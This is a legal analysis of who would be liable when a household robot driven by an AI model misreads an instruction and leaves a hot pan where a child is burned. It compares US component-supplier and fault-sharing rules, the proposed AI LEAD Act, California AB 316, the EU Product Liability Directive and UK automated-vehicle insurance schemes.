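The developer of a general-purpose model would like courts to treat it like a seller of steel or sand. Fischer (2002), a law professor, notes that suppliers of raw materials are seldom liable. But he also cites an example from the Second Restatement in which the seller of raw coffee beans would be liable for a poisoning because the beans were contaminated with arsenic before anyone roasted them.

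The closest precedent for the pan case may be *Toshiba International Corporation v. Shannon Henry and Teresa Henry*, decided by the Texas Court of Appeals. Toshiba made an inverter, a device that controls motor speed in machines ranging from fans to rock crushers. The aluminium company Alcoa used one in a machine that winds up scrap metal, and wired it to a control panel with a single switch for slow and fast. If the switch failed to connect, the inverter received the signal for fast. In September 1998, Shannon Henry's co-worker selected slow and pressed start. The winder started fast, and Henry backed away, caught his trousers and fell. The same fault had occurred ten to twelve times before, and Alcoa's electricians had never managed to reproduce it.

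A jury awarded the Henrys $430,610, but the appeals court held that Toshiba owed them no duty. Toshiba's inverter had worked as designed, and Alcoa had designed the panel.

Like a robot's planner, the inverter turned an instruction into movement, and the machine did something its operator had not asked for. But the inverter correctly followed the signal it received, whereas the model in the pan case received the owner's exact words and still produced the wrong action. The model was the component that failed, so Toshiba's defence would not help the developer in version A.

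The developer's better argument is that a model is not defective just because it sometimes makes mistakes. The family would have to show a defect under the ordinary tests, for example by proving that the developer could have trained the model on more wordings at acceptable cost. Comparisons with rival models would help the family. Wang and colleagues found large differences in how well systems coped with reworded instructions, so the developer of a weak system would find it harder to argue that nobody could do better.

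The raw-material argument is stronger for missing safety features than for misread instructions. The Texas court, following the Restatement, said that a component seller is not liable for leaving out a safety feature that only one use requires. For example, a rule against setting hot objects down below counter height is useful in a kitchen but not in a warehouse, so the developer would probably not be liable for leaving it out. The developer could still be liable for the misreading.

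In *AI Liability Along the Value Chain*, Botero Arcila (2025) applies the law on components and raw materials to AI. She proposes that courts consider each company's expertise, the stage at which safety measures are most efficient, the setting in which the system operates, whether a supplier should foresee particular uses, and how much each company contributed to the harm. In the pan case, these factors favour dividing responsibility by task. The integrator knows about kitchens and can easily add a height rule. The developer can teach the model once, for every robot that uses it, that "hob" means "burner".

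### Advertising, fine-tuning and updates

Many developers now advertise models specifically for robots, but advertising alone probably does not count as substantial participation in the integration. Toshiba supplied a 46-page manual with wiring diagrams and a free telephone number for questions, and the Texas court held that this was not enough. Knowing the buyer's plans may not be enough either. The Tennessee court described an earlier case in which a furnace maker knew how a foundry intended to install its furnace. The installation left an open pit, a man fell in, and the furnace maker was not liable.

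Advertising can still affect liability, because a court is more likely to hold a model to the requirements of a robot than to those of a chatbot if the developer marketed it for household robots.

Under the official comments to section 5, a supplier substantially participates if it designs a part specifically for the finished product, helps change the product to accept the part, or plays a substantial role in choosing which part to use. Building a part to the buyer's specifications does not count, nor does technical advice alone. A developer that trains its model on demonstrations from one company's kitchen robot and helps write the skills that the model calls would probably be participating. An allegation of substantial participation kept Google in the *Garcia* lawsuit.

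Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on new examples, may have the opposite effect if the integrator does it alone, because the developer can then argue that the integrator changed the component. NMOneSource's *Strict products liability; component part*, a model jury instruction from New Mexico, limits this defence by freeing the supplier from liability for a substantial change only if the change was a cause of the harm.

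The family's expert could test this by running the original model and the fine-tuned one in the rebuilt kitchen. If only the fine-tuned model took the pan to the bench, the integrator's training would be the likely cause. Experiments by Jiang and colleagues suggest that this could well happen. But the comparison is not always possible. Some models can barely control a new robot before someone fine-tunes them for it, so the original might never reach the pan.

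The component rule fits remote updates less well because it protects a supplier that hands over a part and has no say in what the buyer builds. A developer that runs its model online can replace the part after the integrator has finished testing. Sending an update to every customer probably does not count as participating in the design of one robot. But if the update made the model worse at following instructions, the family could argue that the updated model was itself defective. The developer could hardly blame the integrator for failing to test a version that did not exist when the robot went on sale. Its defense would be stronger if it had offered a version that did not change and the integrator had chosen automatic updates instead.

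### Five companies and one robot line

The lawsuit over Wanda Holbrook's death shows how the number of defendants in a case can shrink. Holbrook, a maintenance technician at a Michigan auto-parts factory, was dealing with a fault on an automated line in July 2015 when a robot crushed her head. Her husband sued five companies in March 2017. According to Courthouse News, he alleged that FANUC, Nachi and Lincoln Electric had made the robots, and that Flex-N-Gate and Prodomax had helped with the installation.

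One robot maker left the case *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al* in August 2019, according to Law360. Its engineer had visited the factory and sworn that none of its robots were near the accident, and the judge accepted this before the formal exchange of evidence began. Butler Snow's *It Wasn’t Me* (2019) recommends this approach to other defendants as an inexpensive way to get out of a lawsuit. A model developer could use it too if the robot's records showed that another company's model was running.

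The parties agreed in June 2021 to dismiss FANUC, which had supplied the robots on the line, so no judge decided whether the component rule protected it. In *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al* (2021), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Michigan then released Flex-N-Gate, which had ordered the line but had neither made nor sold it. That left Prodomax, the integrator, which had designed, built and installed the line.

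In the same opinion, the judge considered whether the line's software was a product. Holbrook's husband claimed that the companies had been negligent in programming the line's controller, and he argued that the program was not a product. Michigan limits damages in product cases, so the companies argued that it was. The judge agreed with the companies and held that the program was a component of the line and part of its design. The husband therefore could not bring a separate negligence claim, and his damages would be limited unless a jury found gross negligence. In a state with such a limit, the family in the pan case might not want a court to call the model a product.

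### Misuse and later changes

Prodomax also argued that Holbrook had misused the line. A robot had jammed while reaching over a partly lowered wall between two zones. The safety procedure required her to leave the first zone, shut down the second from outside and enter it through its own door. She climbed over the wall instead. The second zone was still running, and a robot from a third zone came in and killed her.

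Michigan law protects a manufacturer from liability for misuse unless the misuse was reasonably foreseeable. The court found that Prodomax had foreseen the misuse, because its engineering manager testified that the wall was there partly to stop people from crossing. The wall stood only 37 inches above a platform beside it. Prodomax replied that it had received no reports of anyone climbing over and that no reasonable person would do something so dangerous. The judge rejected both arguments and allowed the product claims to continue.

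This reasoning helps the family in version C. The integrator gave owners a switch to turn the function off and a warning that burns could result, so it plainly foresaw that they might use it. But foreseeability defeats only the misuse defence. The family would still have to prove a defect, such as a function that stays off until somebody remembers to turn it back on. In *Holbrook*, the line was reprogrammed within hours of the death so that opening any one door shut down all the zones involved, which is useful evidence that a safer design was possible.

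A customer's physical changes to a machine can be a stronger defence than misuse. In *Jones v. W + M Automation, Inc* (2006), a New York Appellate Division case, a robotic loading system at a General Motors plant hit Thomas Jones, pinned him and seriously injured his head. When General Motors bought the system in 1986, nobody could get inside its fence while it was running. General Motors later installed a sliding gate without an interlock, the device that stops a machine when a gate opens. Jones presumably used that gate in 1995.

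The court dismissed the claims against every supplier in the appeal. Siemens and a wiring company had made only components, and those were not defective. The company that designed the system was not liable because the system was safe until General Motors changed it. Jones could not rely on an industry standard either, because it did not apply to that system and the design complied with it anyway.

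The owner in version C only used a switch that came with the robot, which is a much smaller change than General Motors made when it cut a new gate in a fence. The integrator would have a defence closer to the one in *Jones* if the owner had installed unofficial software to remove a height rule that the robot offered no way to turn off. *Jones* would help the model developer more than the integrator, because the developer did not design the switch. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) similarly argues that a developer's liability should shrink when someone further down the supply chain removes safeguards.

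An intervening cause is a later event that breaks the link between a defendant's fault and the injury. The trial judge in *Davis* found one in the factory's installation of the press and its decision to switch off the light curtain. An event that the defendant should have expected usually does not break the link, so a child touching a pan on a low bench is unlikely to do so in any version of the pan case. The owner's decision to switch off the safety function is more likely to break it, at least for the developer.

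### When the injured person is an employee

Davis, Jones and Holbrook were all hurt at work, and all the lawsuits were against suppliers. The reason is workers' compensation, an insurance system that pays injured employees whether or not anyone was careless but, in exchange, generally bars them from suing their employers. The benefits usually exclude pain and suffering, so a badly injured worker has good reason to look for another company to sue.

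The employer may be seriously at fault and still pay little. Federal safety rules required an interlock on the General Motors gate, and the government fined the company. In Holbrook's case, Food Manufacturing's *Widower Sues Equipment Manufacturers* reports a $7,000 fine for her employer, which had not been using the lockout procedure that keeps machines off during repairs.

A supplier that compensates a worker may be unable to recover any of the cost from the employer. In January 1979, Robert Williams, a Ford employee, entered a robotic storage area to investigate a malfunction, and a transfer vehicle struck him from behind and crushed him. According to the Michigan Court of Appeals' *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc.* (1987), a jury found Litton, which had designed the system, liable for negligence and breach of warranty, and awarded $10 million. Litton settled for less and then tried without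 success to recover the money from Ford, arguing that Ford had promised to train its workers and to keep them out unless the lockout was on.

In *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (1989), the Michigan Supreme Court ruled against Litton, holding that workers' compensation law protected Ford from having to contribute. Litton could have recovered if Ford had expressly agreed to cover its losses (indemnify it), but a promise to take precautions did not count as such an agreement. Litton also could not claim to be a blameless company paying for someone else's mistake, because the lawsuit had accused Litton itself of negligence.

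The child in the pan case is a visitor, so workers' compensation does not affect the claim. It would if the robot worked in a restaurant and burned a cook. Even if the restaurant, as the user, had given the vague instruction and switched off the safety function, the cook would usually have to sue the integrator and the developer, because workers' compensation generally bars suits against an employer. A company that sells robots to restaurants should therefore ask for an express indemnity in the sales contract.

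### Shares of fault and missing money

Under comparative fault, the jury gives each responsible party a percentage, and an injured person who was partly to blame receives that much less. Exlitem's *$10.3M Verdict in CT Workplace Injury Lawsuit* describes a May 2025 Connecticut case in which a die cutter injured a worker, Mark Garbitini. The jury valued his loss at $12 million and assigned 85.71% of the fault to Sun Automation Group and 14.29% to him, so his award fell to about $10.3 million. A few states still follow contributory negligence, which gives injured people nothing if they were even slightly at fault. Other states bar recovery only when the injured person's share of the fault reaches 50% or 51%.

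These rules matter little to the burned child, whose family should worry more about whether the responsible parties can pay.

Suppose a jury assigns 50% of the $400,000 loss to the integrator, 30% to the owner and 20% to the developer, but the integrator is a bankrupt start-up with no insurance. This is a realistic danger because, as *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out, the companies that adapt models for particular uses are often smaller and less technically capable than the developers.

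| Rule | What each solvent party may have to pay | What the family can collect |
|---|---|---|
| Several liability | Developer $80,000; owner $120,000 | $200,000 |
| Joint and several liability | Either one up to $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Joint liability only for a party with at least 51% of the fault | Developer $80,000; owner $120,000 | $200,000 |

Several liability limits each party to its own share, so the family bears the bankrupt integrator's half. Joint and several liability lets the family collect the full amount from any one party. If the developer paid the full $400,000, it could ask the owner for $120,000, but it would still have paid $280,000 despite bearing only 20% of the fault. Some states avoid both results by dividing the integrator's share among the remaining parties in proportion to their fault. The developer would then pay $160,000 and the owner $240,000.

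The 51% threshold offers the injured person little protection here. If the jury raised the integrator's share to 60%, the integrator would become liable for the whole loss but would still have no money to pay it.

Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, explain that an injured person can bring a product claim against anyone in the supply chain. That could include the shop that sold the robot, although many states protect shops that only resold a product. The owner's home insurance may matter more in practice, because a family might hesitate to sue a friend who owns the robot but be willing to claim from the friend's insurer.

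Juries may also shift blame in ways the law does not intend. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors and divide fault for accidents involving generative AI, such as a faked kidnapping call and a loss of data. At first, 36% assigned some fault to the AI system. The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and asked them to divide the blame again. In 27% to 73% of the cases where participants had blamed the AI, depending on the measure, some of that blame moved to the victim or the user, not only to the company that deployed the system.

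The participants worked alone online, and none of the accidents involved a robot, so real juries might behave differently. Still, the finding should worry the owner in version B. A juror who blames the robot has to assign that share of the blame to someone else, and the person who gave the vague instruction is an obvious choice.

In the last stage of the experiment, participants learned how their percentages would affect the payments, but they rarely moved a share across a threshold in response. Nguyen and colleagues therefore suggest joint and several liability for anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care. This would protect a burned child if the integrator went bankrupt, but because the owner is also a user, an owner with 30% of the fault could have to pay the whole $400,000.

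Dividing fault by percentage also assumes that someone can prove what each company contributed. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* describes a chain in which one company supplies the data, another trains the model, a third fine-tunes it and a fourth deploys it. The paper suggests borrowing from the American law on cleaning up polluted sites, under which each contributor is liable for its share unless it proves otherwise. In the pan case, the developer and the integrator would have to produce the test results they hold.

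### What contracts can and cannot change

The companies can agree in advance on who will pay. Gabison and Xian argue that they need to, because a developer cannot predict how customers will use its system and does not want a risk it cannot measure. Nguyen and colleagues left the split between developer and deployer out of their experiment because two corporations can settle it between themselves.

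Licences for robot models mostly protect the developer. If an integrator put Gemini Robotics ER 2 in a cooking robot despite the licence's ban on safety-critical uses, Google DeepMind could argue that the integrator had broken the contract and was responsible for any resulting harm.

Physical Intelligence published the code for π0.5 under the Apache License 2.0, a standard open-source licence. The licence provides the software "as is", without any warranty. It makes users responsible for deciding whether the software suits their purpose and excludes contributors' liability to them for damages. A company must indemnify the original contributors only if it offers its own customers a warranty, and only against claims that result from that warranty.

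None of these terms binds the burned child, who did not accept a licence or buy a robot. A contract generally limits only the rights of the people who agreed to it, so the disclaimer does not prevent the family from suing the developer.

An indemnity changes who finally bears the cost but doesn't affect whom the family can sue. If the developer paid the child $80,000 and the integrator had agreed to indemnify it, the developer could ask the integrator for the money back. If the integrator were bankrupt, the developer would probably get little or nothing. A large developer that insists on an indemnity from a small start-up may therefore have less protection than it thinks, unless it also requires the start-up to carry insurance.

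The integrator's terms of sale could also limit the owner's rights, or require the owner to cover claims by guests. A court might refuse to enforce such a clause against a consumer, particularly if it was buried in a long set of terms that the owner accepted on a screen.

### The AI LEAD Act and California's AB 316

The *AI LEAD Act*, a bill in the U.S. Senate, would replace some of these rules. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it on 29 September 2025, and it went to the Judiciary Committee. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. If it passed, it would cover lawsuits filed from then on, including those about earlier injuries.

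The bill divides the parties into developers and deployers. A developer is anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies an AI system. A deployer is anyone who uses or operates one, whether for personal or commercial purposes. The owner of a kitchen robot would therefore be a deployer. The integrator could be either, but would probably count as a developer if it wrote the robot's software.

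Developers would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken express promises and defective products. A deployer would be liable as a developer only if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. A substantial modification is a deliberate change to the system's purpose, design or use that the developer neither authorized nor reasonably anticipated, so fine-tuning that the developer invited would not qualify.

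A court would have to dismiss a deployer that had done neither of these things, provided the developer was in the lawsuit and able to pay. This is almost the reverse of the component supplier rule. In *Davis* and *Jones*, makers of sound components left the case, and *Holbrook* continued against the integrator. Under the bill, an integrator that counted as a deployer could leave the case, and the family would then be suing the company that trained the model.

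The Senate Judiciary Committee's summary of the bill, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, explains that a deployer could be held liable in the developer's place if the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach. The deployer could then try to recover the money from the developer. This makes sense for a company that imports a foreign model. But the definition of a deployer includes people who use AI at home, so a literal reading could make the owner of a kitchen robot liable in place of a bankrupt AI company, which the sponsors probably did not intend.

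The bill is also unclear about shared fault. A developer and a deployer who both contributed to the harm may be jointly and severally liable, but only "for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". Joint and several liability normally means that each can be made to pay the other's portion too. A court might conclude that each pays only its own share, in which case the family could lose part of its compensation if one of them went bankrupt.

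In version C, the owner's use of the off switch would probably not be a substantial modification, because the robot came with the switch. The companies could still argue that it was intentional misuse, and if they succeeded, the owner would be liable as a developer. The bill would also cancel contract terms that waive a deployer's rights or unreasonably limit the developer's liability.

California has already passed a narrower law, Assembly Bill 316, which has been in force since 1 January 2026. It bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law covers all three potential defendants in the pan case, so none of them could use the defence that the robot chose the bench on its own.

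AB 316 removes one excuse but leaves other defences in place. A defendant can still present evidence about causation, what it could have foreseen and the fault of others. The developer could blame the integrator's fine-tuning, and the integrator could blame the owner. The law also does not make anyone automatically liable for what a robot does, so the family must still prove a defect or carelessness. Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions goes further in one respect, because it divides liability between developers and deployers according to their relative fault. However, Nguyen and colleagues note that it applies to discrimination claims, not to claims for burns.

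### Likely defendants in the pan case

The table below is analysis, not decided law. It assumes that an American court treats the model as a product and that the integrator, not the developer, designed the robot. On those assumptions, the integrator is most likely to pay in versions A and B, and the owner could bear the largest share in version C.

| Version | Defendant | Best claim | Main defence |
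|---|---|---|---|
| A: "put the pan on the back burner" | Developer | The model was a defective component because it misread a plain instruction | All such models make some errors, and the integrator fine-tuned this one or should have added a safety layer |
| A | Integrator | Defective design without a height rule or spoken confirmation; careless testing | The change would have cost more than it saved, or the error was too rare for reasonable testing to find |
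| A | Owner | Negligence in not checking where the pan went (weak) | The instruction was clear and the owner had no reason to expect an error |
| B: "put the pan out of the way" | Developer | Failure to warn integrators that the model guesses at vague requests | The words allowed the bench, so the model did not misread them |
| B | Integrator | Negligence in not preparing the robot for vague requests about hot objects | The owner should have been clearer and should have looked |
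| B | Owner | Negligence in giving a vague order about a hot pan with a small child in the house | People ordinarily talk this way, and the integrator sold the robot as able to understand them |
| C: safety function switched off | Developer | The model was a defective component, as in version A | The owner removed the safeguard that would have made the error harmless |
| C | Integrator | Defective design, because the function was a nuisance and stayed off | The robot had the right safeguard and a clear warning about burns |
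| C | Owner | Negligence in ignoring that warning while a child was visiting | The integrator expected owners to switch the function off, and the robot disobeyed a plain instruction |

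## Rules that spare the victim from proving a defect

Almost every claim in the pan case requires the family to prove a defect or somebody's carelessness. They may be able to show that the robot misread an instruction, but not why. In version B, people would disagree about whether it misread anything.

Lawmakers and scholars have developed several ways to help the victim. The mildest makes a defect easier to prove. A stronger rule requires an insurer to pay the victim first and dispute liability with the company afterwards. The strongest rules make a company or an owner pay whether or not the robot was defective.

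### Easier proof in the European Union

European law has made manufacturers strictly liable for defective products since the 1980s, but injured people often struggled to prove the defect. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, keeps the burden of proof on the injured person but lightens it. It also settles some points still open in American courts. The directive treats software as a product, and it treats an online service as a component if the product could not perform one of its functions without it, so a developer that runs its model over the internet cannot avoid the directive by calling the model a service.

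The family in the pan case could sue the integrator as maker of the robot and the developer as maker of a defective component. Both can be jointly and severally liable, which protects the child if one goes bankrupt. No contract term can limit the child's rights. If the robot came from outside the European Union, its importer and the maker's authorized representative in the Union are also liable. If there is neither, the company that stored and shipped the robot is liable too. This could matter when a family orders a cheap humanoid from China.

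The developer has a defence if the defect is attributable to the robot's design or to the integrator's instructions, much as under the American component rule. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the maker's control and then puts it on the market takes on the maker's liability. A modification is substantial if it makes the product more dangerous and changes its performance, purpose or type in a way the maker did not foresee in its risk assessment, unless product safety rules set another threshold. A business that bought used robots, installed a different model and resold them could well take on this liability. The owner in version C would not, because they never put the robot on the market.

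A product is defective if it lacks "the safety that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. This test resembles California's consumer expectations test, but the court asks what people are entitled to expect, so it matters less that few of them have owned a household robot. The family doesn't have to propose a safer design either. The court considers all the circumstances, including how the company presented the product, how people would foreseeably use it, and whether the product can keep learning after it is sold. An advertisement promising that customers can simply talk to the robot would count as part of its presentation.

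### What a court can presume

Once the family has made its claim plausible, the court must order the company to disclose relevant evidence, which would include the robot's log and any tests with reworded instructions. The order must be proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. It can also require the company to present the evidence in a form that outsiders can understand. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the robot was defective.

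A court also presumes a defect if the product failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of injury. The ISO robot standards are voluntary, so failing to meet one would not be enough by itself. The court also presumes a defect if an "obvious malfunction" during foreseeable use caused the damage. The preamble to the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products*, adopted in 2024, gives the example of a glass bottle that explodes.

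The presumption most useful in a case involving a language model applies when the injured person still faces "excessive difficulties" after disclosure, particularly because of technical complexity. The person then only has to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The preamble lists machine learning as an example of complex technology, and the person can show that the difficulties exist without explaining how the AI system works internally. The company can rebut any of these presumptions with evidence.

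Version A fits both the rule on obvious malfunctions and the American malfunction doctrine well. In version B the presumptions help the family less than they seem to, because the family's difficulty is only partly technical. A judge also has to decide whether people are entitled to expect a kitchen robot to keep hot pans away from small children without being told. They probably are if the company sold the robot to ordinary households as able to understand ordinary speech, but a judge could reasonably disagree.

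If the family wins, the owner's vague wording does not reduce what the companies must pay the child, because the owner is a third party. The companies can pay less only if the injured person, or someone the injured person is responsible for, was at fault. Read literally, this rule would protect the child even if the careless owner were the child's parent, since a child is not responsible for a parent.

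Under the directive, a maker can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after the product reached the market. It loses this defence if the defect came from software under its control or from the lack of an update needed for safety. So an integrator whose October update caused a burn could not defend itself by showing that the version it sold in March was safe. The integrator could still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time, though the published misreading tests weaken that argument.

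Before the directive, European courts had begun to relax the rules of proof. Mondaq's *Defective by design* describes a 2015 case about pacemakers and implanted defibrillators made by Boston Scientific. The European Union's highest court held that a device could be defective because its product group failed much more often than normal, without proof that the particular device was faulty. A family could use the same reasoning to argue that a model is defective because it misreads instructions far more often than its rivals. The company would reply that the case concerned devices that keep patients alive, and that nobody knows how often kitchen robots normally misread instructions.

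### When and where the directive applies

The directive covers products that companies put on the market or into service after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 changed this date from 9 December, so the new rules cover a robot first supplied on 9 December. The 1985 directive still governs products marketed earlier.

Each member state has to write the rules into its own law by 9 December, and many are late. In late summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished. Twelve other states had draft laws, and the law firm found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Germany's parliament has since passed its law, in October, and it takes effect on 9 December, according to *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026). Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament as of 4 December,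 according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026).

Because of the delay, a child burned in Salzburg might for a while have a weaker claim than one burned by the same model of robot across the border in Bavaria. An injured person generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company, although national courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can. Northern Ireland must also adopt the directive, as CMS's *Transposition Time* explains, while the rest of the United Kingdom keeps its Consumer Protection Act of 1987.

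The new laws will differ somewhat even after every state has passed one. According to Reed Smith, Finland will continue to deny companies the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect. Finland and Sweden also propose softer wording than "excessive difficulties", which could make that presumption easier for victims to use. Courts may have to decide whether the directive allows the softer wording.

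A companion law never arrived. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify European rules. It would have helped people who sue for fault, by letting courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume a link between a defendant's fault and what the system did. In October 2026, socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability legislation, while a leading centre-right member said the existing AI Act was enough (as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). One of the socialists, Brando Benifei, discussed the gaps left by the withdrawal with Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*

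The burned child loses less from the directive's withdrawal than this debate might suggest. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's house, for which the manufacturer has to pay. From 9 December, a household robot that burns someone will be in the same legal position as the charger. The directive would have mattered more in a claim against the owner, who is not a manufacturer and so is liable only under national rules on fault.

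### An insurer that pays first

Britain has a stronger rule for self-driving vehicles. Part 1 of the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* makes the insurer liable when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while "driving itself on a road or other public place". The victim has to show that the vehicle was driving itself and caused the injury, but doesn't have to show what went wrong with it. If the vehicle is uninsured because the law exempts it from compulsory insurance, as it does some public bodies' vehicles, the owner pays instead.

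HSF Kramer's *Green light for new Automated and Electric Vehicles Act* (2018) explains that the insurer can then try to get its money back by claiming against anyone liable for the accident under ordinary law, such as a manufacturer. The insurer may also recover from an owner who made forbidden changes to the software or failed to install an update they should have known was critical to safety. A victim who was partly to blame may receive less.

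The later *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the government to ensure that every authorized vehicle has an "authorised self-driving entity" at all times. According to CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, this makes a company responsible for how the vehicle drives and protects the person in the driver's seat from prosecution for it. Injured people still claim from the insurer, though the government can also order the company to provide redress. Maílis Carrilho, writing for the website Net Zero Compare in September 2026, gives 2027 as the target for putting the 2024 Act fully into effect, so there is little experience of how the scheme works.

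These laws do not cover household robots, because such a robot is not a vehicle on the government's list and a private kitchen is neither a road nor a public place. The scheme also relies on insurance that drivers already have to buy, and owners of household robots have no comparable duty. To copy the scheme, a legislature would have to require insurance, keep a register of approved robots and name a responsible company for each. The integrator is the natural choice, because it decides which model and safety layer go into the finished robot.

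Germany may offer a closer comparison than Britain. Its law makes the keeper of a car, usually the owner, pay for injuries from the car's operation without proof of fault. In 2026 the government proposed similar liability for e-scooters so that people hurt by them could claim more easily (Hausding 2026, *Regelung für Schadensersatzansprüche bei Unfällen mit E-Rollern*). Like household robots, e-scooters are slow, cheap and numerous. Germans already have to insure e-scooters, which suggests that compulsory insurance can work for machines much smaller than cars.

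The premium need not be high. The invented fleet's yearly loss of $800,000 comes to $80 a robot before the insurer's costs and profit. Across the range calculated earlier, 0.24 to 7.2 injuries a year, the figure could be anywhere from about $10 to $288. An insurer would probably start near the top of that range and lower the premium as it gathered data.

In version B, the insurer would pay the child $400,000 once the family had shown that the robot moved the pan by itself and that the pan caused the burn. Whether the robot had misread "out of the way" would not matter. The insurer could then sue the integrator, and would face the same arguments about vague instructions that the family would have faced. It would be much better able to answer them, since it has money, lawyers and perhaps the records of forty similar burns. If it lost, it would spread the cost over every robot it insures.

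Such a law would have to cover harm from where the robot left things as well as from its movements. A car crash happens while the car is driving, but the child might touch the pan ten minutes after the robot has gone back to the sink. The law should also cover robots under remote control. Otherwise, a family hurt by a robot like NEO would have to prove who was operating it before anyone paid.

### A manufacturer that pays for every injury

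An insurer that pays first can still recover the money from someone at fault. *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* (2019), by the American law professors Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin, proposes a system for self-driving cars in which fault would not matter. Under this system, called "manufacturer enterprise responsibility", manufacturers of highly automated vehicles would pay for bodily injuries arising out of the vehicles' operation, and no one would have to prove a defect. In exchange, injured people would give up their ordinary lawsuits against the manufacturers.

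Abraham and Rabin propose a scheme, similar to workers' compensation, in which manufacturers would pay for accidents involving highly automated vehicles without victims having to prove a defect. They argue that the manufacturer should pay because it controls how the car drives. Once computers do the driving, they expect that there will be little point in arguing about driver error and that disputes over software defects will become slow and expensive. The scheme would start only when highly automated vehicles made up a quarter of all registered vehicles, because until then most crashes would still involve human drivers, for whom the existing rules were made.

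Household robots are far below that threshold. Putting one in a quarter of American homes would take more than 30 million robots, and the whole world has roughly 100,000 humanoids. But the threshold serves less purpose for household robots because they don't share the road with millions of human drivers, so a legislature could start the scheme with the first robot sold.

The phrase "arising out of the operation" is a harder condition to apply. For a car, it mostly means a crash, but a household robot handles things that people keep using long afterwards. The pan in version B would surely qualify, so the integrator would pay the child even if the robot had understood the owner perfectly. But if a robot puts a knife in the usual drawer and a child finds it the next day, it is hard to say whether the injury arose from the robot's operation or from family life. Courts have spent a century deciding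 which injuries arise out of a person's job, and robots would raise similarly difficult cases.

The scheme would also cover injuries not caused by a misreading. If the owner said "put the pan on the bench", the robot obeyed and a child was burned, the integrator would still pay. Suppose the hypothetical fleet has three such burns a year in addition to the two from misreadings. The yearly cost rises from $80 to $200 a robot, and $120 of that pays for accidents in which the robot did as it was told. A legislature could exclude these accidents, but then the companies and the families would again have to argue in court about what the instruction meant.

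### Is a household robot abnormally dangerous?

American courts can already hold people liable without proof of a defect for abnormally dangerous activities, of which blasting with dynamite is the usual example. Under the Third Restatement's volume on physical harm, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common use.

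Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts should apply strict liability to the training and deployment of advanced AI systems whose abilities and behaviour their developers cannot reliably predict or control. If even a careful developer cannot make such a system safe, negligence law leaves the remaining risk with the public. Weil also proposes compulsory insurance, and punitive damages when a modest injury shows that a company risked a catastrophe for which no court could make it pay.

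A kitchen robot probably fails the first condition. The hypothetical fleet burns one person for every ten million hot objects it handles. Reasonable care also removes most of the risk, since the height rule prevents 90% of the burns. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a federal appeals court refused to impose strict liability on the shipper of a toxic chemical that had leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago. Judge Richard Posner reasoned that care could have prevented the leak, so negligence law was adequate. An integrator would make the same argument about burns from hot pans.

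Household robots do meet the second condition today, because few people own one. But a court that relied on their rarity would be making a rule that would no longer apply once they became common.

In version B, the family would almost certainly fail if they applied Weil's argument to the developer instead. They might try, particularly if the robot ran on one of the most powerful general-purpose models, because a misreading is a small case of a system doing something its user did not want. But strict liability for a dangerous activity covers only the kind of harm that makes the activity abnormally dangerous, so someone who trips over a crate of dynamite cannot rely on it. Weil's argument depends on the possibility of catastrophe, whereas harm from a pan on a bench is an ordinary household accident.

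### The owner as employer

The remaining rule makes the person who gave the instruction pay. An employer has to pay when an employee carelessly injures someone in the course of the job, even if the employer was not careless. Some scholars have suggested treating machines similarly. Diamantis, for example, argued in *Employed Algorithms* (2023) that a corporation should be liable for harm caused by an algorithm it controls and benefits from.

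The ordinary rule has three conditions, and a household robot easily meets only one of them. Moving the pan was part of the robot's work, so the accident happened within the scope of its job. But the rule also requires the employee to have committed a wrong, which a machine cannot legally do. To apply the rule, courts would have to hold the robot to the standard of a careful human helper, which it would probably fail in version B.

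The employer must also have the right to control how the employee works. The owner of a kitchen robot decides what it should do, but the integrator and the developer have decided how it grips a pan and how it interprets "out of the way". The owner therefore looks more like someone who hires an independent contractor, such as a plumber, and is usually not liable for the contractor's carelessness. By this test, the integrator and the developer resemble an employer at least as much as the owner does.

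If a court applied the rule to the owner anyway, the owner in version B would owe the whole $400,000, even if nobody showed that the words were careless. Many American home insurance policies provide only $100,000 of liability cover, which would leave the owner to pay $300,000. An employer can in theory recover its loss from a careless employee, but a robot has no money. The owner would have to sue the integrator and prove a defect, which the rule spared the victim from doing.

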